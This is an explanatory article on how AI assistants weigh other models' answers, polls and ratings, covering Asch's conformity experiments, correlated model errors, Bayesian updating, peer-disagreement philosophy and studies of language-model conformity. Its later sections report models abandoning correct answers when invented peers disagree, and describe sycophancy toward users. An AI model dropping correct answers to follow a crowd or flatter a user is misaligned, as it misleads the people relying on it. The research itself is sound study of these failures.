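# How an AI assistant should respond to other models' answers, polls and ratings in its prompt

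## The situation and the terms needed to describe it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often receive a question together with answers that others have already given to it. These *peer answers* may come from other models or from people, one at a time or added up into a vote, a poll or a rating. They can help an assistant catch its own mistake, and they can also lead it to give up an answer that was right. How much they should count depends on what the question is about. Take three prompts:

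- "Which country has the most time zones, counting overseas territories? (A) France (B) Russia (C) United States. Five other models answered B."
- "Is it wrong to read my fourteen-year-old's messages without telling her? In a poll, 70% of parents said no."
- "Suggest a name for our grey kitten. Three other chatbots all suggested Smoky."

Prompts like these come up in ordinary use. A user who doubts one chatbot pastes its reply into another and asks whether it is right. An assistant with a search tool reads product pages that carry star ratings. Companies use models to grade other models' work, and a grader may see how earlier graders voted before it gives its own verdict. Agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, also work in teams and read one another's conclusions as they go. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) mentions collaborative coding, autonomous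 research teams and debate systems. Often nobody means to put pressure on the model, and the other answers are just part of the text it reads before it replies.

### Facts, values and arbitrary choices

The right answer to the time-zone question is France, with twelve zones to Russia's eleven, whatever the five models wrote. On a factual question like this, peer answers are evidence, and the assistant has to judge how good that evidence is. That depends partly on how often such sources are right and partly on whether they reached their answers separately. Models that learned from much the same text tend to make the same mistakes, and "Russia" is a natural one because Russia is by far the largest country. This tendency of sources to be wrong on the same questions, often in the same way, is called *correlated errors*, and it makes five matching answers weaker evidence than they seem. The *effective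 number of sources* is how many fully independent sources would carry as much information as the group does. For five near-copies of one model, it could be barely more than one.

If it was done properly, the poll of parents is good evidence of what parents think. Whether reading the messages is wrong is a separate question, and a parent who sides with the 30% is not mistaken in the way that the answer "Russia" is. The majority may have good reasons, which an assistant can pass on, but the count alone doesn't show what they are.

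The kitten question has no correct answer, and Smoky is a perfectly good name. Whether to repeat or avoid the earlier suggestions depends only on what the user wants, and someone who asks a fourth chatbot after three identical replies probably wants a different name. But two people trying to pick the same meeting place without talking to each other would want the answer everyone else gives. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, built their tests around a similarly arbitrary choice. They gave a model a private preference for an apple, told it that two other people favoured a banana, and asked it to vote on which fruit to display in a room.

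An assistant that handles all three prompts alike will get at least one of them wrong. If it treats every peer answer as evidence of what is true, it will take the poll as showing what is morally right and suggest Smoky again because three sources have confirmed it. But it will also make mistakes if it treats every peer answer as mere opinion, because it will then ignore five well-informed sources when they correct it on a date or a dosage.

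Many questions are partly factual and partly about values or taste. Whether to read the daughter's messages depends partly on whether monitoring keeps teenagers safer, which is the factual part, and partly on how much privacy a fourteen-year-old is owed. A restaurant's 4.6-star rating reflects both the cleanliness of the kitchen and the reviewers' taste in noodles. Even choosing a name can raise a factual question, such as whether another company already owns the trademark. The reasonable course is to separate the parts and count the peer answers as evidence only on the factual one.

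### Asch's line experiments

Psychologists studied this situation in people decades before anyone could study it in machines. The best-known experiments are Solomon Asch's from the 1950s, described in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956). A student joined a group in a classroom, and for each of eighteen comparisons, everyone took turns saying aloud which of three lines matched a standard line. The others were all working for the experimenter, and on twelve of the comparisons they unanimously named a line whose length was off by between three quarters of an inch and an inch and three quarters. The student answered next to last. Students who judged the lines alone were right more than 99% of the time.

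*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports that 123 students under this pressure accepted the group's wrong judgment in 36.8% of their choices. Soffer and colleagues cite the 1951 report for a slightly lower rate of about 32%, which fell to 5.5% when a single ally gave the correct answer. Published rates differ partly because of how conformity is counted. *Proposal of a Double Diamond Model of Social Response* (Nail, Di Domenico and MacDonald, 2013) splits the 1956 data into 33.4% conformity and 3.3% compromise, where the student picked a line between the right one and the group's. Together these make 36.7%, almost the same as the 1955 figure. Errors rose from 3.6% with one opponent to 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three, but Asch found no substantial rise beyond that, even with fifteen.

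These results show independence as well as conformity, though they are better known for the conformity. Close to two thirds of the answers stayed correct against a unanimous group, and about a quarter of the students never gave way. Asch held that people's wish to stand on their own judgment is as real as their tendency to conform.

It matters more for AI assistants that the design could not test whether people would accept a correction they needed. Whenever the group disagreed with the student, the group was wrong, and a student who ignored it would almost certainly have been right. The experiment therefore measures only how well people hold on to a correct answer.

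People also go along with a group on questions that have no right answer. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the line task with 210 participants and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when participants were paid for correct answers. They then put political statements to people in the same kind of group, and 38% of responses conformed to the group's.

### Two reasons for following a group

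Asch interviewed the students who had yielded and found that their reasons differed widely. Some had quickly decided "I am wrong, they are right." Others had gone along so as "not to spoil your results." Deutsch and Gerard gave the two reasons their current names in the 1955 paper *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. *Informational influence* leads someone to "accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality." *Normative influence* leads someone to meet others' expectations to fit in or win approval.

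To separate the two influences, they changed the social setting and kept the same lines. Over two rounds of the task, with 24 wrong majorities in all, students sitting face to face with the group made an average of 7.08 errors in the group's direction. Students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button made 5.92. Another set of students also sat behind partitions, but the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors. These students made 12.47 errors, more than twice as many as those behind partitions with no prize. The prize made them team-mates, and seven of the fifteen mentioned, without prompting, a sense of obligation to the group. It gave them no new reason to think the others could see better. The errors made behind partitions without a prize are harder to attribute to either influence, because some students had not grasped that their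 answers were anonymous.

Writing an answer down first had a large effect too. Behind the partitions, students who noted their own judgment on a sheet that nobody would collect made an average of only 1.37 errors. Deutsch and Gerard attributed this to a tendency to stay consistent with oneself. That tendency helped here because the group was always wrong, but it would have kept students from learning from a better-informed group.

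Whether a language model can want approval is an open question, but we can use the distinction without settling it. An experimenter can keep the information in a prompt fixed and vary only the social stakes, for instance by making a vote named or anonymous, as Bito and colleagues do with models. If the model's answer changes, the change is due to something other than evidence.

*Sycophancy* means giving a user's stated view more weight than its support warrants. It is closely related to conformity, but the pressure comes from the user rather than from third parties. The two often occur together, as when a user pastes in another chatbot's reply and adds "this seems right to me."

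### Why a contrarian is not independent

The psychologist Richard Willis distinguished two ways of not following a group. Somebody who shows *independence* knows what the group expects and gives it zero weight, while somebody who shows *anticonformity* does the opposite of what the group expects. Willis objected that a single scale, running from people who follow the group to people who don't, puts both kinds of behaviour at the same end. *An Experimental Study of Three Response Modes in Social Influence Situations* (Willis and Hollander, 1963) set out the alternative, to which Willis returned in a 1965 paper. Willis drew conformity, independence and anticonformity as the corners of a triangle and counted the whole side joining conformity to anticonformity as "pure dependence behavior."

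To predict what a conformist will answer, one has to know what the group answered. The same is true of a contrarian, who rejects the group's answer. Suppose an assistant would correctly answer "France" if it saw no other answers. When five models answer "Russia", a contrarian assistant still answers "France" and looks firm. When the five answer "France", it drops the right answer only because the others gave it.

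Willis and Hollander had subjects judge a line, see a partner's judgment, and judge again. The share of disagreements in which a subject keeps the first judgment, *i*, is not enough to measure independence, because a subject who always contradicts the partner would get a perfect score for both independence and anticonformity. They therefore multiplied *i* by *u*, the share of *agreements* in which the subject keeps the first judgment. A subject who always contradicts the partner abandons every judgment they share, so *u* and the independence score *u* × *i* are both zero. They measured net conformity separately as *c* − *a*, where *c* is the share of disagreements in which the subject switches to the partner's side and *a* is the share of agreements in which the subject switches away.

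They then tried to produce each behaviour on purpose, in three groups of twelve students. Feedback made the partner look right 90% of the time in the first group and the subject look right 90% of the time in the second. In the third, the partner looked right only 10% of the time, and subjects earned points for beating the partner. Net conformity, which can run from −1 to 1, averaged 0.54, 0.08 and −0.14 in the three groups. In the third group it fell from 0.07 over the first twenty judgments to −0.30 over the last twenty. The experimenters changed several things at once, so the result does not show which change caused the differences.

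The students in the third group who went against their partner most often tended to rate the partner as extremely helpful. This was reasonable, because when there are only two options, a partner who is wrong nine times in ten is as informative as one who is right nine times in ten. Moving away from an answer can be sound judgment if the source's record justifies it. *Contrarianism* is moving away from an answer merely because others gave it. It seems to have been very rare among Asch's students. Nail and colleagues count 984 responses that could have moved away from the majority's position, of which only one did.

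Willis's term "independence" is awkward for AI assistants because it covers giving no weight to anyone else's answer, and an assistant that does this will also ignore sources that could have corrected it. A better name for keeping one's own answer whatever the peer answers are worth is *stubbornness*. *Independence* can then mean the desirable behaviour, which is judging peer answers on their merits and following them only when they are good evidence. Recent work on models uses these terms inconsistently. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) also use "independence" for judging on the merits, but they credit Willis with calling a refusal to move "anticonformity", when Willis's scheme classes it as independence.

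Each of these labels is relative to a source. A teenager who defies her parents may be copying her friends, as Nail and colleagues point out. Likewise, an assistant that rejects five models' answers because the user plainly distrusts AI is contrarian towards the models and sycophantic towards the user.

### Comparing with the answer alone

None of this behaviour is visible in a single reply. An assistant that answers "Russia" after reading that five models answered "Russia" may have copied them, or may have believed it all along. The natural comparison is with the *answer alone*, the answer the same model gives to the same question without the peer answers. *Conformity* is a move from the answer alone to the peers' answer, whether or not the move is an improvement. A *harmful revision* is a change from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing peer answers, and a *beneficial revision* is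 a change from a wrong answer to a right one. For the time-zone question, where France is correct, the main cases look like this:

| Answer alone | Peers' answer | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Russia | Russia | Conformity; a harmful revision |
| Russia | France | France | Conformity; a beneficial revision |
| France | Russia | France | Independence, stubbornness or contrarianism |
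| Russia | France | Russia | A missed correction |
| France | France | United States | A harmful revision that suggests contrarianism |

The third row is the reason to test with peers who are right as well as peers who are wrong. In that row, a model that weighs evidence, a model that never changes its answer and a model that always disagrees all give the same reply, so only their behaviour on other questions can distinguish them. A single changed answer may also be due to chance, since many models vary somewhat from one run to the next. In the cases of the daughter's messages and the kitten, harmful and beneficial revision have no clear meaning because there is no agreed right answer. Conformity still has a clear meaning in those cases, and one can measure it in the same way.

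One model's final answer can become a peer answer for another. If a sixth model writes "Russia" because five others did, a seventh will see six votes, although the sixth added no judgment of its own. An *information cascade* is a series of choices in which each chooser copies the earlier ones.

Developers can change how a model reacts to peer answers by training it further, and three methods come up most often. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they train the model to imitate good replies to example prompts. In *preference training*, people or other models compare pairs of replies, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes replies, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

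## How much other answers are worth as evidence on a factual question

Suppose an assistant believes that France has the most time zones and then reads that five other models answered Russia. How far its confidence should fall depends on how sure it was, how often the other models are right, and how much their mistakes overlap. If all three are known, the new confidence can be calculated using probability theory. The overlap is usually the hardest to find out, and whether the assistant should change its answer at all can depend on it.

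### From one source to five

The calculation is simplest for a yes/no question. It uses *odds*, the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. An assistant that is 80% sure has odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, multiplies these odds by a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if the answer is right divided by its probability if the answer is wrong.

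If a source answers correctly with probability *q*, whichever answer is true, it agrees with the assistant with probability *q* when the assistant is right and 1 − *q* when the assistant is wrong. Agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the assistant is right by a factor of *q*/(1 − *q*), and disagreement divides them by the same factor. For a source that is right 70% of the time, the factor is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. For a source that tosses a coin, it is 1, so the odds don't change. For a source that is usually wrong, it is below 1, so the source's agreement counts against an answer, as with the unreliable partner in Willis and Hollander's experiment.

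Now let five sources, each 70% accurate, all disagree with an assistant that is 80% sure. If they are independent, meaning that one source's mistake on a question makes another's no more likely, the five factors multiply:

4 ÷ 2.33⁵ ≈ 4 ÷ 69 ≈ 0.058

Odds of 0.058 are a probability of about 5% that the assistant's original answer is right, so it should switch and be fairly confident in the new answer. It should already switch after the second disagreement, because the first lowers that probability from 80% to 63% and the second lowers it to 42%. Although the assistant is more reliable than either of those two sources, their combined answers outweigh its own. Researchers also compare how real models revise their answers with this calculation.

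### Counting sources that share mistakes

When the sources' errors are correlated, multiplying five full factors counts some of the same evidence several times. The usual correction replaces the number of sources, *n*, with the effective number:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the error correlation, which is the average correlation between two sources' scores when each source scores 1 on questions it gets wrong and 0 on questions it gets right. At *r* = 0 the five sources count as five, and at *r* = 1 they count as one.

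The formula comes from survey sampling, where neighbours tend to give similar answers. If *n* measurements each have variance *v* and every pair has correlation *r*, their average has variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent measurements has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number.

Researchers measured *r* = 0.68 for repeated runs of the same small model. At that value, five sources count as 5/3.72, or about 1.3, independent sources. Using that number as the exponent in place of 5 divides the odds by about 3.1 instead of 69. The assistant's confidence then falls from 80% to about 56%, and it should keep its answer. More sources of the same kind would hardly change this, because the effective number approaches 1/*r*, here about 1.5, as *n* grows. A thousand matching votes would still leave the assistant at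 about 54%.

Using the effective number as an exponent is an approximation. The formula is exact for the variance of an average, but Bayes' rule needs the probability of the whole pattern of votes, which can differ for the same *r*. Suppose the five sources share one judgment on a random 68% of questions and judge separately on the rest. The correlation is then exactly 0.68. All five are right on 53% of questions and all five are wrong on 20.5%, so a unanimous vote has a likelihood ratio of 2.6 and the assistant should end at 61%. If difficulty instead varies smoothly across questions (following a beta distribution), the same accuracy and *r* give 55%.

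Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them are wrong together. In Chen's data, all 67 models missed the same competition mathematics problem 5.2% of the time, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. The observed figure rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that unanimity in a large group can be weaker evidence than the pairwise correlations imply. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) allows the overlap in errors to differ between cases where the right verdict is yes and cases where it is no, so a unanimous yes and a unanimous no from the same panel can deserve different weights.

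### How far models' errors overlap

The broadest measurements of shared errors come from public leaderboards. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong on a multiple-choice question. On the Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models and had three wrong options per question, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more of their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, so consulting several of the best models may not provide independent opinions.

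The value of *r* depends only on whether models fail on the same questions. When a question has more than two options, it also matters which wrong answer they pick. A 70% accurate source that spread its mistakes evenly over three wrong options would pick each one only 10% of the time, so its vote would multiply the odds of its option against a rival by 7, compared with 2.33 on a yes/no question. Real mistakes tend to cluster on one tempting option, as "Russia" does in the time-zone question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 87% of a source's mistakes go to the tempting option, its vote for that option multiplies the odds by only about 2.7. A majority vote of the fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model had the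 right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

Forecasting gives some of the highest correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, on 568 resolved yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The errors of each pair of models correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, and leaving out questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. Part of the models' high correlation comes from how error is measured, because it is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. Putting a figure such as 0.77 straight into the formula for right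 and wrong answers would therefore exaggerate the discount.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), Begin, Gho and colleagues had ten agents, all running the same small Llama model, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent working alone (70.2%), and expanding it from five agents to forty made no clear difference. To rule out the market as the cause, they also tested models from four families outside the market. Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models.

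Begin and colleagues trace much of the overlap to preference training. In one family of models released at successive stages of training, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after this step, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger version. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, so the absolute figures may be higher than on ordinary questions.

Companies also use models as judges, and studies have measured how much those judges' errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Human annotators were worth between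 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, so people's errors also overlap, though less. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) tested 32 models on similar tasks and found that they were still worth only about two votes.

Other panels did somewhat better. The ten judges in Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges, although the most accurate judges overlapped more. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of model and prompt on labelling products for online shops. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the whole panel was worth about 2.6 independent judges. It still outperformed every individual judge, so a panel with a low effective number can still be useful.

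The table applies these correlations to the earlier example, in which five sources, each 70% accurate, contradict an assistant that is 80% sure.

| Sources | Error correlation | Five count as | Assistant's confidence falls to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 5 | 5% |
| Ten judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 2.7 | 29% |
| 21 judge set-ups (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.0 | 41% |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.0 | 43% |
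| Different small models (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 1.9 | 44% |
| Fifteen models on mixed questions (Chen) | 0.46 | 1.8 | 47% |
| Runs of one small model (Begin and colleagues) | 0.68 | 1.3 | 56% |

With five different models, the assistant usually ends up near even odds, and small changes in the assumptions could tip the odds either way. It would then do better to look the answer up than to decide by counting the models' answers.

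### Whether the overlap depends on the baseline

These measurements all compare the observed agreement between models with the agreement expected if the models were independent. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the result depends heavily on how much agreement one expects. Two students who have never met will both pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones, and their errors will correlate for that reason alone. The three researchers reanalyzed the leaderboards from the 2025 study, which Garg also worked on, and added question difficulty to the baseline. The excess correlation shrank a great deal, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

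But difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers, which can hide correlation between the models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, those models appeared unrelated, because the method counted every shared mistake as a sign of a hard question. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They conclude that the Helm data cannot show whether the agreement comes from related models or from hard questions. In the HuggingFace data, the models clustered by who had built them, which difficulty does not explain.

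Kohli used disagreement among human annotators as another measure of an item's difficulty, and found that it accounted for only 7% to 14% of the main panel's shortfall compared with independent judges. That does not fully answer the objection, because a sentence can be clear to people and still hard for every model.

The choice of baseline matters less to an assistant reading five votes for Russia than to someone asking whether companies' models have become too alike. The assistant needs to know how likely all five would be to say "Russia" if Russia were wrong, and that is likely whether the cause is shared training or a trick question. The exception is when the assistant can recognise a question as hard. It should then assume its sources are less accurate on that question, which already accounts for some of the correlation. Applying the full discount for correlation as well would count the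 same weakness twice.

### Followers and the weight of numbers

Philosophers met the same problem in asking how ordinary people should choose between experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and asks whether the size of the following should impress an outsider. Call the guru X, a follower Y, and the claim they both accept H. The likelihood ratio for their two beliefs together is

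[P(X believes H | H true) × P(Y believes H | X believes H, H true)] ÷ [P(X believes H | H false) × P(Y believes H | X believes H, H false)]

A blind follower agrees with the guru whether H is true or false, so both terms for Y are 1 and cancel, leaving only the guru's ratio. They also cancel if Y accepts only 80% of what the guru believes, as long as Y is equally likely to accept it when it is true and when it is false, because both terms are then 0.8. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector".

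A second opinion from Y adds evidence for X's belief only if Y is more likely to share that belief when it is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may have reached the belief separately, for instance by running another experiment, or Y may have heard X's reasons, looked hard for flaws and found none.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may treat experts as independent until we have reason not to. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties. His reply seems even stronger for language models, given the correlations above. If a prompt contains five matching answers with no information about where they came from, an assistant has no good reason to count them as five independent pieces of evidence.

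In 2013 Jennifer Lackey challenged the idea that dependent opinions add nothing. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains the challenge with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad checked the answer first, or at least made sure that Beth was good at logic, Chad's agreement is some evidence that the answer is right. If Chad copied blindly, Chad was not thinking rationally about the problem, and we can disregard Chad's opinion for that reason. Lackey argued that in either case we don't need a principle that dependent opinions count for nothing, and that among people who are equally competent and informed, the number who hold an opinion does matter as evidence.

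Barnett accepts that a checked copy is worth something as evidence but keeps the principle. In Barnett's counterexample, millions of people tell a chicken's sex from the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. One person, Dawn, uses the bird's head movements, which are just as reliable. If the millions say a chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, it is equally likely to be either, even though everyone is competent and no one has copied, because the millions of votes all report the result of a single method.

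On Barnett's account, the value of agreement depends on whether we could have predicted it beforehand. Chad's agreement with Beth adds nothing if it was certain, but it adds some evidence if Chad might have caught a mistake, and we can work out how much. Suppose Beth is right five times in six, and Chad corrects half of Beth's mistakes and never spoils a right answer. We should be 83% confident in Beth's answer alone, and 91% confident after Chad has let it stand. If Chad were as accurate as Beth and had worked separately, their agreement would raise our confidence to 96%.

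Two reliable people will often agree just because both are right, so Barnett tests for independence by holding the true answer fixed and asking whether one person's success still makes the other's more likely. Students with the same teacher fail this test if the teacher explained some topics badly, even though none of them copied. Models trained on the same text are in a similar position. Another of Barnett's cases fits a model that reports the majority view of several others. However reliable its report is, it adds no evidence once we have seen the others' answers. An information cascade, in which people copy earlier votes, has a similar effect.

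Dependence can also make the agreement of two sources worth more than that of two independent sources, if they are strong in different areas and rarely make the same mistake. In the formula, *r* is then negative, and the effective number of sources is larger than the actual number.

### When the other answers come from copies

Asking a model the same question twice is like asking two people who use the same chicken-sexing method, except that models usually choose their words partly at random, so the two answers can differ. If an assistant and its copy are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, with an error correlation of 0.68, they will agree on about 90% of questions. When they agree, the answer is right 83% of the time, so the copy's support adds only three percentage points. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and since they are the same model there is no reason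 to favour either, so confidence drops to 50%.

A copy's disagreement is therefore much more informative than its agreement. If four of five copies contradict the assistant, its own answer was probably atypical, and the majority answer is the better guess at what the model would usually say, though that usual answer may still be wrong.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) measured how well a model's agreement with itself predicts correctness, using 265,000 answers that 53 graduate students collected. A model answered each question fifty times. Agreement among the fifty answers correlated with correctness in every comparison, but only weakly. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on about three quarters of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less and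 was slightly more accurate. These models date from 2025, and a stronger model would get more of the questions right, but an answer that a model gives consistently may still be wrong.

Agreement among copies of one model can still help show which answers to double-check. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that a panel of runs from one model can be less accurate than a panel of different models but better indicate when its answer is reliable.

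An assistant will often not know whether it is reading a copy, because two products with different names may run on the same model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, though the researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two.

### Reasons and checkable steps

When a source gives only an answer, the assistant has to rely on the source's track record. If the source also gives a reason, the assistant may not need the track record at all. Suppose the question is whether 2,047 is prime. Five models answer yes, and a sixth answers no because 2,047 = 23 × 89. The assistant can do the multiplication itself, and then the five votes hardly matter. Even if it got one multiplication in a thousand wrong, the check would shift the odds by a factor of about 1,000, compared with 69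 for five independent sources that are each 70% accurate.

A source's reputation is a clue to whether there are good grounds for its answer, and it loses its value to the extent that the assistant can examine those grounds itself. The essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* explains this with the example of a sprinkler that runs at night and makes the pavement slippery. Knowing that it is night helps someone judge whether the pavement is slippery, but not if they already know that the sprinkler is on.

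Most arguments are harder to check than a multiplication. A long medical argument may be persuasive and still depend on a trial result that the assistant cannot look up, in which case the source's reliability matters again. Barnett's test also applies to persuasive arguments. If Beth is so persuasive that Chad would have accepted a bad argument as readily as a good one, his agreement adds little evidence. An assistant convinced by another model's explanation should ask whether a wrong explanation would have been just as convincing, since a model trained on the same text may well be good at producing explanations that the assistant finds natural.

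### Disagreement between equals

Goldman's outsider has no opinion on the subject, but an assistant usually has one before it weighs the others. Philosophers have argued for two decades about how someone should respond when an *epistemic peer*, a person with the same evidence and the same ability to judge it, disagrees with them. In a well-known example from David Christensen's 2007 paper *Epistemology of Disagreement: The Good News*, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement*, from the same year, also argues for giving a peer's view the same weight as one's own.

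*Conciliatory* views of this kind require people to move towards a reliable peer's answer even if their own reasoning was faultless. The rationale is that I can't dismiss your answer on the ground that mine is correct, because we disagree about whether mine is correct. On *steadfast* views, someone who responded correctly to the evidence may keep their view. Thomas Kelly defended a steadfast view in early work, but later held in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the reasonable response depends on both the original evidence and the peers' opinions. Two peers who disagree therefore need not end up with the same view if one reasoned well and the other badly.

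The two sides agree that opinions add little evidence when they depend on one another. Barnett quotes Elga as saying that an outside opinion should move us only to the extent that it is independent of those we have already counted, and Kelly as saying that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence."

Lackey (2010), in *What should we do when we disagree?*, argues that steadfast views have trouble explaining why many independent dissenters should eventually change someone's mind, and that conciliatory views give too much weight to a single dissenter when many other peers agree with us. Lackey proposes that how much someone should change their mind depends on how well justified their original confidence was.

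Under the odds calculation, an assistant that is 80% sure should fall to exactly 50% when one peer of 80% accuracy disagrees, as the conciliatory view recommends. If four independent peers of the same accuracy already agree with the assistant, its odds start at 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, and a single dissenter only reduces them to 256 to 1. Enough independent dissenters will overturn any starting confidence short of certainty. So Bayes' rule avoids both of Lackey's problems if the starting confidence is right.

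The remaining disagreement is largely about that figure. A steadfast assistant bases it on the disputed argument, while a conciliatory one bases it on its record on similar questions, to avoid using the argument as evidence for itself. Ding's results favour using the record in ordinary cases, because a model can be as consistent about wrong answers as about right ones and may not be able to tell from its own confidence which it has given. The argument deserves more weight when the assistant can check it independently, such as by running a calculation or consulting a list of France's overseas territories and their time zones.

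## What models do when other answers contradict a factual answer

Researchers have adapted Asch's conformity experiment to language models by asking them exam questions and showing them invented answers from others. The models often give up a correct answer when others contradict it. How often this happens depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and how the source is labelled. Much of the detailed evidence comes from small models, and a recent test in which current commercial models graded answers found a much weaker effect.

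### The first tests

*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early systematic test. It used four small *open-weight* models (7 to 9 billion parameters each), whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them. The prompt was a dialogue in which one to nine participants all gave the same wrong answer before the model's turn. A model might correctly answer Peterhouse when asked alone for the oldest college in Cambridge, but switch to King's after several participants said King's.

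Conformity generally rose with the number of participants who gave the same answer. When the participants gave a mixture of answers, adding more of them had little effect on the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, the model tested most closely. Agreement among the participants, rather than the dialogue format, therefore misled the model.

The models also conformed more when they were less accurate or less confident. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy in a subject and its conformity had a correlation of −0.78. When answering alone, a model tended to be more confident on the questions where it never conformed. This pattern fits the odds calculation, in which the same votes should move an unsure assistant further. The effect of tone is harder to justify. Confident phrasing such as "King's, of course!" increased conformity in all four models, but hesitant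 phrasing reduced it in two and increased it in the other two. Adding one participant who gave a different wrong answer reduced conformity, mostly in the two models that had conformed most.

Of the factual questions, Zhu and colleagues kept only those that the model answered correctly on its own. Like Asch, they could therefore measure changes from a correct answer to a wrong one, but not the reverse.

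*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested how eleven models respond to both right and wrong answers from other agents. Its benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice questions, most of which require some reasoning. Six other agents answer before the model does, and they are either all right or all wrong. When the agents were wrong, GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of its time, gave up 24.4% of its right answers, and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model in the test, gave up 10.0%. The small Qwen2-7B gave up 95.3%, but it also corrected 98.7% of its mistakes when the agents were right, so it was copying almost everything. For six of the seven Qwen and Llama models with detailed figures, the share of wrong answers corrected after seeing right agents was larger than the share of right answers given up after seeing wrong ones. For Qwen2-72B, the shares were 56.1%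 and 28.9%.

Two more versions of the test gave the agents a track record. In one, the agents answered correctly for five rounds and then all gave the same wrong answer. Nobody told the model who had been right, so it could learn the agents' record only by judging their answers itself. GPT-4o gave up 37.9% of its right answers in this version. A source with a good record deserves more weight, so some increase in this rate is reasonable.

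The other version reversed the order, with five rounds of wrong answers followed by a right one. The agents ended up giving the answer that the model would have given alone, but many models dropped it anyway. Llama 3.1 8B went from right to wrong on 91.2% of these questions, Llama 3.1 405B on 43.2% and GPT-4o on 26.6%. Five mistakes in a row are a good reason to discount a source, and perhaps to lean slightly against it, but rarely to abandon an answer one was sure of. The models seem to have been contrarian, though the measure counts every wrong final answer, so some of the errors could instead reflect a general loss of accuracy after reading so many wrong answers.

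Larger models generally did better. Weng and colleagues measured the share of right answers that a model kept under both kinds of track record, which rose from 19.6% for Qwen2-7B to 57.6% for Qwen2-72B.

### Wrong majorities and right ones

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, directly compared harmful and beneficial revision. They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all about two years old by then, on 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven datasets, ranging from logic puzzles to popular misconceptions. Each model first answered alone. It then read short replies from six invented peers, such as "I am leaning toward (D)", that gave no reasons, and answered again with its first answer still in view.

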